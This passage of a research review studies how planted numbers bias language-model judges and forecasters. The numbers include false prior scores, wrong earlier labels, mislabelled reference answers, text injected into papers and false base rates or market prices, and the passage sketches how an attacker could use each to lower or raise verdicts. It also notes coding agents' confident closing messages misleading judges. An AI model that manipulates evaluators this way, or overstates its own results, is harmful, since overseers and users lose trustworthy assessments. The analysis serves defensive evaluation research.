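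Bose's study gives a clear example of the second problem, using a version of the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third went along with the group. gpt-oss-120b never conformed when nothing in the prompt identified the experiment, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named it. In some of those trials, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group.

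Familiar content can greatly affect how often a model conforms. When given the experiment's name and instructed to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook version but only 3.8% on a version with invented symbols. A researcher who ran only the textbook version might have concluded that the model was prone to social pressure.

In some prompts, Bose told gpt-oss-120b that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. The median anchoring index stayed at 0.000 on familiar facts and rose only from 0.951 to 1.010 on invented quantities. The model therefore does not seem to have been imitating the textbook result, and the warning did not make it more cautious either.

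Contamination probably does more to hide anchoring in this model than to create it. If Bose had used only general-knowledge questions, the model would have looked immune. Invented quantities avoid that problem but leave the model with nothing except the anchor. Low scores on familiar questions and high scores on invented ones therefore both need careful interpretation. Jhang also lists exposure to public questions as a limitation of the newer study.

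### How the choice of experiment changes the answer

Researchers also have to decide which models to test, how to word the prompt and how to introduce the anchor. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such decisions can affect the result. Vaccaro tested every combination of these choices:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts: one with a human-like persona, one with an incentive and one with neither
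- three distances for the anchor: low, medium and high
- three ways of delivering it: as a comparison, embedded or incidental
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: keep them or remove them

That makes 2,430 versions of the experiment, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0, where estimates differed by more than the anchors did. Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people. A researcher could choose which results to publish and report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. Even agreement between three models from different companies could come from selecting three that happened to agree.

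Vaccaro uses this to illustrate the problem and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real. Some of the most extreme values may be noise, because each index comes from a single question and the formula divides by the distance between the anchors. If random variation moves two estimates 5 units apart, the index is 0.5 or −0.5 when the anchors are 10 units apart, but only 0.05 or −0.05 when they are 100 apart. The width of the range is therefore better evidence of how fragile a single experiment can be than of how strongly models anchor.

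This caution applies to an earlier pricing experiment. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared five models, with 20 runs per model under each of two anchoring conditions. It reports an anchoring index of 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer in every run. Twenty identical answers to one question are little better as evidence of immunity than a single answer would be. A different product or price could have produced a different result.

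Bose cites a broader study by Pagliaro (2026), which covered 11 biases in eight models. For most of the biases, differences in prompt wording created more uncertainty than random variation between runs did. Pagliaro also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities, in line with the results for gpt-oss-120b.

Researchers can address this by deliberately varying the important choices and reporting all the results. AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, partly does this. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them by inserting them into the prompt in several ways.

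A defender who measures an anchoring index of zero on a single prompt has ruled out very little, because an attacker can try other values and wordings.

### Comparing models with people

Few of these results are on the same scale, so it is hard to say whether models anchor more or less than people. Bose uses the index of Jacowitz and Kahneman and compares the model with a human figure of about 0.49. gpt-oss-120b scored far below that figure on familiar facts and about twice as high as it on invented quantities. This comparison is imperfect because the human participants were estimating real quantities that they knew something about.

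Jhang's logarithmic index can give a different number from Jacowitz and Kahneman's original formula for the same answers. For their question about the Mississippi, the original formula gives 0.62 and the logarithmic one about 0.48. The studies also spaced their anchors differently, with the high Mississippi anchor nearly 29 times the low one and Jhang's high anchors only 2.25 times the low ones. For these reasons, Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 does not show that it anchors about twice as strongly as a person.

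Raw shifts can mislead in a similar way. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo tested six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and found a median shift of 7.17 percentage points between the low and high anchors. The wheel experiment produced a 20-point shift in people's answers. Valencia-Clavijo warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the human figure comes from answers to one question and the model figure from calculated expectations across several.

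The effect sizes from courtroom research do not carry over to models either, because Cohen's d depends on how much answers vary within each group, and much of that variation comes from disagreement between people. Repeated runs of one model may hardly vary. If a model always answered 100 after a low anchor and 101 after a high one, the variation within each group would be zero and d would be infinite, even though the anchor moved the estimate by only 1%.

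## What does an earlier score in the context do to a model judge?

A model cannot recall the right score for a new summary or story the way it can recall the length of a river. Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip ran the main experiment on how an earlier score in the context affects the next one.

### One text, three prompts

The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer to each. They asked it for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. They wanted answers that would normally score between 3 and 5, close enough to the pass mark of 4.0 that a modest shift in score could change whether they passed.

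Eight models judged each answer under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. A second prompt added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third, with full metadata, included that notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below 3.99. The answer never changed, so a judge unaffected by earlier evaluations should have given it the same average score under all three conditions.

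With four temperature settings and 100 calls per combination, the experiment made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. With so many repetitions, we can estimate each judge's average for each text precisely, but we can learn little from them about how the judge would score a different text. To account for this, the researchers drew five texts at random from each category, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the effect. They did this 10,000 times, and their 95% intervals cover the middle 95% of the results.

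### How far the scores fell

The table compares the full metadata with the baseline prompt, averaged over all texts and temperatures. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of scores that reached 4.0.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
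| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, but its wide interval implies that some texts lost far more than others. GPT-4.1's drop was smaller and more consistent. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose, but the rise could be chance. Model size does not explain the pattern, because the smallest of the three Llama models changed the most and the middle one the least. Temperature made no consistent difference.

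Ranking the judges by Cohen's d would give a different order. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell only about a third as far as Claude's, but they were much less spread out, so it has the largest d, at 0.71 in absolute terms.

Some of the drop could be a ceiling effect, since a text that already scores 5 can only go down. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with the 60 combinations of judge and text whose baseline average was at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the whole drop.

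Scores for code reviews fell much less than scores for the other tasks. Averaged over all eight judges, they fell by 0.047, compared with 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summaries and 0.338 for factual answers. Perhaps a bug gives the judge something definite to base its score on. But each category had only five texts, and in a related experiment code review was the most vulnerable.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The model's most common verdict changed between the two settings in about 29% of the comparisons about code, 11% of those about forum comments and 6% of those about healthy meals. Five outside raters also disagreed most about the code items, so how debatable an item is may matter more than whether it contains code.

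### How a small shift rejects good work

Suppose a judge's scores for a batch of answers follow a bell curve with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The pass mark of 4.0 is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average, so about 75% of the answers pass. If every score drops by 0.41, GPT-4.1's average shift, the average becomes 3.79. The pass mark is then 0.7 standard deviations above the average, and only about 24% of the answers pass, so two-thirds of those that would have passed now fail.

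These numbers are invented, but they are close to the results of one of the real summarisation tasks, where GPT-4.1 gave the same text an average score of 4.245 without metadata and 3.817 with it.

The same shift lowers the pass rate less when a batch's average score is further from the pass mark. If the average starts at 4.7, the pass rate falls from 99% to 83%. If it starts at 3.5, only 5% would have passed even without the shift. This is presumably why GPT-4.1's acceptance rate across all 20 texts fell by 14.40 points rather than the 51 points in the example. It also explains why, in the two right-hand columns of the table, a larger change in score does not always come with a larger drop in acceptance. Gemma-2-9B's scores moved less than a third as far as Llama-3.2-3B's, yet its acceptance rate fell by almost twice as much.

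Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same sensitivity in judges that had seen no prior score. They compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had experience in the relevant occupations. Both rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, and 7 or more counted as acceptable. In one set-up, gpt-oss-120b gave scores only 0.12 points higher than the workers' on average, but it accepted 78.4% of the responses, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Its scores were bunched near the threshold, where small differences decide the outcome. Across all the set-ups, acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A low anchor can do much more harm to a judge whose scores are just above the threshold than to one that already rejects nearly everything.

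In a revision loop the damage could add up, because each failed answer comes back with a low score attached. If revising changed nothing and each round were an independent draw, an answer with a 75% chance of passing would need 1.3 more rounds on average, and one with a 24% chance would need about four. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run such a loop, and a real revision would usually improve the work, so this calculation only indicates how an old score could waste effort without anyone attacking the system.

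### When the earlier verdict is a label

Many judges sort items into categories instead of scoring them. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier label affects such a judge, using 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled just under half of them correctly. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge the samples with and without an earlier label in the metadata.

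The classifier had mislabelled 222 samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.62%) without metadata, but only 25 (11.26%) when shown the classifier's wrong label. It repeated the classifier's exact mistake on 181 samples, up from 146. A sender whose prohibited message slips past the first check would therefore benefit if the second check were given the first one's result.

The researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the metadata of each of the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly. When shown the false label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or 10.18% (95% interval about 6% to 15%). Its accuracy on the 219 samples fell from 76.26% to 68.49%.

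An earlier label could still help a judge, because the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels and so could not measure any gain from correct ones. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples without metadata (49%), about the same as the old classifier, so a genuine label from an equally accurate source would deserve some weight. The researchers also cite research on human raters in which earlier scores helped people whose individual ratings were noisy.

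Someone with write access to the record would remove that benefit by choosing which samples get a false label. The drop from 167 correct answers to 150 is a reasonable first estimate of the harm in that case, though it comes from one model and one fairly small set of messages.

### Did the number cause the shift?

Besides the prior score, the full metadata included an attempt number and had a different layout from the plain revision notice. A judge might mark down a fourth attempt because it suggests a struggling writer. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these influences. Separating them would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

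The revision notice alone can lower scores. On one creative-writing task, which the researchers picked because the effect there was large, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with only the notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. The notice, which contained no score, accounted for nearly a third of the drop.

The compliance results, however, point strongly to the earlier verdict as the cause. With only a revision notice, GPT-4.1 corrected 51 of the classifier's errors, about the same as the 48 it corrected at baseline. The false labels are even clearer evidence. When they were added, GPT-4.1 gave 17 fewer correct answers, and its agreement with the false label rose from 25 samples to 41. Its use of the other wrong label hardly changed, going from 27 samples to 28. If the metadata had merely made GPT-4.1 doubt its own reading, it should have chosen both wrong labels more often. An attempt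 number can't explain the shift toward the false label, because it doesn't indicate which wrong label to choose.

There is less evidence for numerical scores. On the summarisation task where GPT-4.1's score fell from 4.245 to 3.817, the researchers kept the attempt number at 2 and varied only the prior score, between 1.0 and 3.9. Each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27, which is equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27, somewhat below the usual human range. On the creative-writing task, though, GPT-4.1's score almost always began with a 4 whichever low prior score it was given, so the mere presence of the metadata may have caused most of the effect there.

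Other experiments confirm that context can change a judge's verdict even without a number. In Temkit's test, the earlier answers contained no scores, but verdicts still changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of these changes must be chance, because the models did not always give the same verdict twice, even in fresh conversations.

The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts change a judge's answers, but it doesn't reliably show in which direction. Temkit concludes that any history, even an evenly balanced one, pushes judges towards "no". But under the paper's own formula, the negative values it reports after mostly-"no" and balanced histories mean that judges moved away from "no". In a follow-up on code review, every history tested also made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B more likely to say "yes".

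Extra context can also push different judges in opposite directions. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had judges rate the same answer with and without comments from six simulated people. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all the comments supported the correct answer and lower ones when they all supported a wrong answer. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse. One possible reason is contrast, since a mediocre answer may look better beside six bad ones. If planted scores can also produce contrast, an attacker who doesn't know which judge will read the number risks moving the verdict the wrong way.

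### Could a high score raise a grade?

Submitters usually want a higher mark, but no one seems to have published a test of whether a high prior score would get weak work accepted.

For a rough guess based on the summarisation task, suppose that a planted score pulls the verdict 27% of the way towards itself, whether it is high or low. A planted 5.0 would then lift an answer worth 3.7 to about 4.05, which passes, and an answer worth 3.5 to about 3.9, which still fails. Only answers worth more than about 3.6 would pass. But the pull may not be symmetrical. A low mark could pull harder than a perfect one because it is more plausible, especially when the answer has obvious faults.

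The compliance experiment probably included some anchors that favoured the sender. Of the 219 samples in the false-label test, 100 were prohibited and 119 were drifting. Assuming that drifting is the milder offence, both possible wrong labels were more lenient than the truth for a prohibited sample, and one of the two was more lenient for a drifting sample. Random assignment should therefore have made nearly three-quarters of the false labels favourable to the sender. The paper does not report how many of the 17 switches were to a more lenient label, which would be the most useful number for judging the risk of inflation.

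A test of authorship labels provides better evidence that metadata can raise a score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, then rate one another's selections. Because the elements were already written, no judge could recognise an author by style. The researchers labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, and some labels were false.

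On a seven-point scale, selections averaged about 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the "other" label, regardless of who made them. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own. Compared with unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores on average and the "other" label lowered them. The gap between the labels is about 7% of the scale's range, similar to GPT-4.1's 8% drop after a low prior score. A false line of metadata can therefore inflate a score, though an authorship claim may work quite differently from a number.

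### Newer judges

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges, and newer models have since been released. In Jhang's estimation tests, random numbers had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is newer than the Claude judge that lost 0.7 of a point. But a prior score looks genuine and concerns work the judge has never seen, so a model could ignore random numbers and still be influenced by an earlier score.

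The judges in the authorship test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models can still be misled by metadata. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that newer judges can be stricter or more lenient than older ones, and may even rank the same work differently. A pipeline's operator would therefore have to repeat the comparison, with and without the prior score, whenever the judge changes.

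## Can examples, reference answers or the graded work itself carry the number?

A judge's prompt can still contain marks after the prior-score metadata that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested is removed. Many prompts include a reference answer with its mark, or graded samples that show what each mark means. When a judge scores several qualities in one reply, the marks it has already written remain in its context. The submitted work may also contain numbers.

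### Reference answers with a mark attached

Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were using a model judge to assess a financial advice assistant when they noticed that adding a single example of a 4-point response to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) then studied this systematically in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They call it reference answer score bias, meaning a shift in a judge's scores when its prompt includes a reference answer with a particular mark attached.

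The researchers used two datasets in which people had already scored the responses, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001). Each task came with a reference answer worth the full 5 marks. To get references worth 1 to 4 marks, they had one OpenAI model write an answer that fitted the rubric's description of each mark and another check it, repeating this until the two matched. Five judges then scored the same responses with and without a reference.

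The table shows how scores changed when the researchers added the full-mark reference. The average change is in points on the five-point scale, regardless of direction, and includes unchanged scores as zero.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench: scores changed | BiGGen Bench: average change | FLASK: scores changed | FLASK: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
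| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

GPT-4o was usually the steadiest judge when the researchers changed other parts of the prompt. For instance, replacing the marks 1 to 5 with Roman numerals changed about 16% of its scores on these datasets, but adding a full-mark reference changed nearly half of them.

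Most of these score changes were probably improvements. On both datasets, judges agreed with the human scores best, or nearly best, when they had a reference answer that had earned full marks, presumably because a good answer shows a judge what to look for. The share of scores that change is therefore a poor measure of harm, and an operator who removed every reference to be safe would lose some accuracy.

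References with lower marks had a more worrying effect, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's mark, from 1 to 4. References therefore seem able to raise scores as well as lower them, although Li and colleagues show this through the overall distribution of scores, which does not reveal how many weak responses gained a point. Even a reference marked 4 would mostly have lowered DeepSeek-V3's scores, since the model gave more than half of the responses a 5 when it had no reference.

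This clustering looks like a mistake rather than a sensible use of the example. The responses were the same every time, so the marks they deserved did not change. An accurate example of 2-point work shows a judge what a 2 looks like, but it is no reason to expect the next response to be worth 2.

Whether the number was responsible is less clear, because the text of the reference changed along with its mark. A "reference answer" is usually a model solution, so a judge may have given the attached mark to any answer that resembled the text. Researchers would have to keep the text fixed and change only the mark to isolate the number's effect.

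An attacker with access to the reference answer could mislabel its score. If the attacker labelled a full-mark answer as a 3, a judge that carefully compared submissions with it would give equally good work a 3. The judge would be misinformed rather than biased, so comparing more carefully would not help.

### Scored examples as a deliberate aid

Some developers deliberately put a number in the prompt, hoping to steady the judge's scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers to each question. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and was correct only if it gave the best answer the highest score, with ties counted as errors.

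For each question, the researchers picked another question at random, had the same model score one of its answers, and showed the judge that question, answer and score as a "previously evaluated example". The example answer was correct in the "high" version and incorrect in the "low" version. A third version showed one of each, and a fourth took the example from a different category, such as mathematics instead of safety. The table gives the judge's accuracy with a single score per answer and with the average of eight scores.

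| Scores per answer | No example | Low | High | Both | Different category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.7% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 72.4% |
| Average of eight | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, every kind of example helped slightly. The low example helped most, perhaps because a judge finds it easier to tell an answer from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one. Lail and Markham take the result for the different category as a sign that examples help the judge use the scale in general. But that gain was only 0.7 percentage points, and the baseline's margin of error is ±2.1 points. Averaging eight scores removed any benefit from the examples.

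A scored example could still shift the judge's scores without this test detecting it, because the test measures only whether the judge ranks four answers correctly. If an example raised all four scores by a point, the ranking and accuracy would stay the same, but an answer that deserved a 6 would now pass a threshold of 7. The examples also had genuine scores from the same model, so the experiment cannot show what a false score would do.

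A balanced set of examples seems to help more than a single one. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), researchers gave an essay grader 12 marked essays, two for each score level. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large misses more than small ones, rose by 26.5%. The share of exactly correct marks rose by 4.89 percentage points overall, but for essays that deserved a 4 it rose from 42.7% to 61.2%. Because the examples cover every level, the prompt contains no single mark that could bias the grader towards it.

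The choice of examples can also make grading worse. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), graders guessed the marks of several sample essays and saw the correct mark after each guess. When the researchers chose samples that resembled the essay to be graded, very good or very bad samples often misled a grader that had started out acceptably, and its marks leaned towards those of the most recent samples.

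A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better. However, when the researchers presented these from best to worst, the grades tended to be lower, as one would expect if the last sample had the most influence. They then tried other orders. All the marks in these prompts were genuine, so someone who controlled only the selection or order of the samples might be able to shift a grade without planting a false number.

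### The judge's own earlier marks

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the model gives an essay a 2 for structure and then scores the grammar, the 2 is part of its context.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) gave early evidence that this matters. They asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of that gap arises because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, and such low variation tends to weaken any correlation.

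The researchers also moved coherence to different positions in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the experts on it. Agreement (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking) was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The decline is small and slightly uneven, and the model is now several generations old.

Newer studies confirm that scoring several things together changes the marks, but they make it seem less likely that simple anchoring fully explains the change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts a model gave one criterion at a time with those it gave in a single reply. On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched on 88.7% of individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't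 account for these differences, because the models gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a test unchanged.

The more criteria a judge handled at once, the further its marks drifted from those it gave when scoring each criterion separately. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's marks differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the criteria changed the marks too. The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. In ten sample replies, Qwen3-14B devoted about 17% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while analysing the second.

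In one worked example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factual accuracy when it scored them separately, but 4 and 2 when it scored them together. If earlier marks simply attracted later ones, the two marks would not have moved apart. One example proves little, but it suggests that an earlier mark sometimes pushes a later one away, which is a contrast effect. The replies also contained written analysis, so the words of an earlier assessment may matter more than its number.

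*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes closer to isolating the marks. Judges scored Brazilian school-leaving essays on five competencies, in replies with room for little besides the marks. Sunkavalli measured halo, the tendency of a rater's sub-scores to rise and fall together more than the pupil's real abilities would explain. It is a correlation, so 0 means no halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

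A judge that grades each competency in a separate call can't see its other marks, so the halo that remained must have another source, such as a general impression of the essay. Separate calls removed half of the halo, which is a rough upper limit on what visible marks contributed, because the change also took the other competencies out of the judge's task.

People show halo too. On English essays that two trained raters had also scored, no model judge showed more halo than the rater who showed the most. An earlier comparison, across different essays and rubrics, had suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

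Some developers already avoid such effects by scoring one criterion per call, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), though this takes more calls. Another option is to train models to reason about each criterion as if they saw it alone. The researchers who studied rubric interference did this and raised the match between Qwen3-14B's joint and separate marks on scientific answers from 76.8% to 90.0%.

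Outsiders cannot write a judge's earlier marks, so this route is less useful to an attacker than the others. An author who knew the order of the criteria could focus on the first one and hope that a good mark there would raise the later ones. That might not work, because the marks move so unevenly.

### Figures in the submitted work

An author can state that a program passed 94% of its tests, or that an earlier reviewer rated it 4.8 out of 5. The test result, if true, is evidence about the program, while the rating is already a score on the judge's own scale. To learn how much either number moves a grade, researchers would need to change only that number and compare the scores. Few such experiments exist, and the closest published ones each change or measure something else.

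The study closest in design is Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and had two open models review them. Some of the errors were numerical, such as an abstract that gave a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results section still reported 2.25. Given the text without figures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 1% of the numerical contradictions and Pixtral-Large caught 36%. Telling the models to cross-check claims raised the detection rate across all error types from 12.1% to 22.2%.

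So an inflated number would often survive review by these models, even when the same paper contradicted it. But Alharbi measured whether reviewers noticed the errors, not whether the errors raised the scores. A reviewer may miss a wrong number because it ignores the number, in which case the number would not affect the score. The scores also hardly tracked quality. Without figures, both models gave every group of papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, including those that people had clearly rejected.

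There is evidence that words in a paper can raise its score. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) found that a model reviewer gave higher scores after the researchers added exaggerated praise to key sections. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that text injected into a paper to manipulate its reviewers can also change scores. Neither result shows whether a number alone would have an effect.

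A larger experiment found no effect from coding agents' claims about their own work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three judges decide whether software patches by AI coding agents fixed a reported fault. The judges saw each patch alone, with the agent's closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different fault. About 820 of the patches given to each judge had failed their tests.

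When the judges also saw the agent's own message, the share of failed patches they accepted fell by 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three differences could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals include a rise of at most 3.5 points. In the main part of the study, where the judges saw only patches, they were often fooled, typically accepting between 40% and 66% of the failed ones.

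This is reassuring about ordinary self-reports, but the messages came from agents doing their work, not from someone searching for the most persuasive claim. The experiment also tested whole messages, whether or not they contained figures. The judges could see the code, and they might rely more on a number they couldn't check, such as a customer satisfaction rating, much as the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment followed a colleague's impossible statistics. Li also cites research by Advani (2026) in which confident closing messages did mislead judges.

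*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, points out that most evidence on model judges concerns the quality of short outputs. To decide whether a reported result is genuine, a judge has to read a long report and search the files behind it, so a good record as a grader is weak evidence that it would catch a false number.

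## Can a planted base rate or market price bend a model forecaster?

A forecaster who ignores base rates and market prices will usually do worse, whereas a grader can ignore an essay's earlier grade and still grade it well. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents for a $1 payout implies a chance of about 30%.

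*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives a sense of how accurate such numbers can be. The study scored forecasts on 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Market prices scored 0.074. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that turned out yes, would have scored 0.127. The study's forecasters were all built on small language models, and the best scored 0.159 without seeing the prices.

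Using base rates and market prices is good forecasting practice, and someone who plants a false one exploits that practice. A defender can't simply tell a forecaster to disregard these numbers, because its forecasts would probably get worse.

### What a false base rate does to a perfect reasoner

Suppose a forecaster is judging whether a company will default on its debts, and a warning signal has just appeared. The signal appears for 90% of companies that later default and 10% of those that don't. The company's chance of defaulting depends heavily on how common defaults are. The table shows what happens among 1,000 companies, using the rates from one of Jhang's experiments.

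| Base rate of default | Signal appears, company defaults | Signal appears, no default | Chance of default given the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.33% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50.00% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79.41% |

If the true base rate is 1% and someone plants a figure of 10%, a perfect reasoner's forecast rises from about 8% to 50% given the same evidence. The error comes from misinformation rather than bias, because the reasoner handled a false number correctly.

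The same calculation is simpler in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

The true base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the planted rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which are 11 times higher. The signal here multiplies the odds by 9 in both cases, so the planted rate makes the final odds 11 times too high. The error would be the same for a signal of any strength.

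The number of percentage points a false base rate adds to the forecast depends on the signal. With no signal, the forecast rises from 1% to 10%. With a signal that has an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate, it rises from 13.91% to 64.00%. If the signal were 1,000 times as common among companies that default as among those that don't, the forecast would rise only from 91% to 99%. A false base rate of this size distorts the forecast most when the genuine evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming.

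### Do models follow the base rates they read?

Jhang's Experiment C tested this with newly written scenarios, 20 of them in the main test. Each prompt gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test, and asked for the probability after a positive result. Jhang converted the base rates and the models' answers to log odds and fitted a line to them. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts to the base rate exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and a slope of 0 means it ignores the base rate.

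When the models gave a single answer, all six configurations had average slopes within about 0.002 of 1 and small errors. Even Qwen3-8B, which had almost copied random numbers in Jhang's anchoring test, did the calculation nearly perfectly. The task was so easy for the models that Jhang reports the results only descriptively.

People often do much worse. Research that Jhang cites finds that they tend to neglect base rates stated as probabilities, and do better with counts such as 10 in 1,000. Someone who neglects base rates will often forecast badly, but is also little affected by a planted base rate. But if a model does the arithmetic perfectly, any error in the planted rate carries over fully into its forecast.

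These were self-contained puzzles, though, in which the models had no reason to doubt the base rate and no way to check it. The results show that models can use a stated base rate, but they don't show that models would believe a false one about a real event.

Performance also varied much more when Jhang put the same kind of problem into a short story. gpt-oss-120b was still off by less than half a percentage point on average. Qwen3-8B's answers on the usual percentage scale were off by about 33 points, and 14 of its 32 answers roughly matched one of the percentages in the story. An attacker would find such a model harder to steer, because a planted base rate of 10% would make no difference if the model repeated the test's 90% hit rate instead.

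### How much forecasters rely on the crowd

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that searches the web for up to ten steps, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it goes. Murphy tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and for these the prompt included the crowd's estimate, usually a market price. Murphy describes adding this estimate "as an anchor" and calls it the most powerful single input for such questions.

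The table shows Brier Index scores on those 200 questions. The index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The simpler agent searches the web but keeps no summary of its beliefs. Cassi is another company's forecasting system.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Crowd estimate alone, no model | 81.5 |
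| Murphy's agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 |
| Cassi | 82.0 |
| Simpler agent, GPT-5.4 | 80.4 |
| Simpler agent, Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 |
| Simpler agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 |

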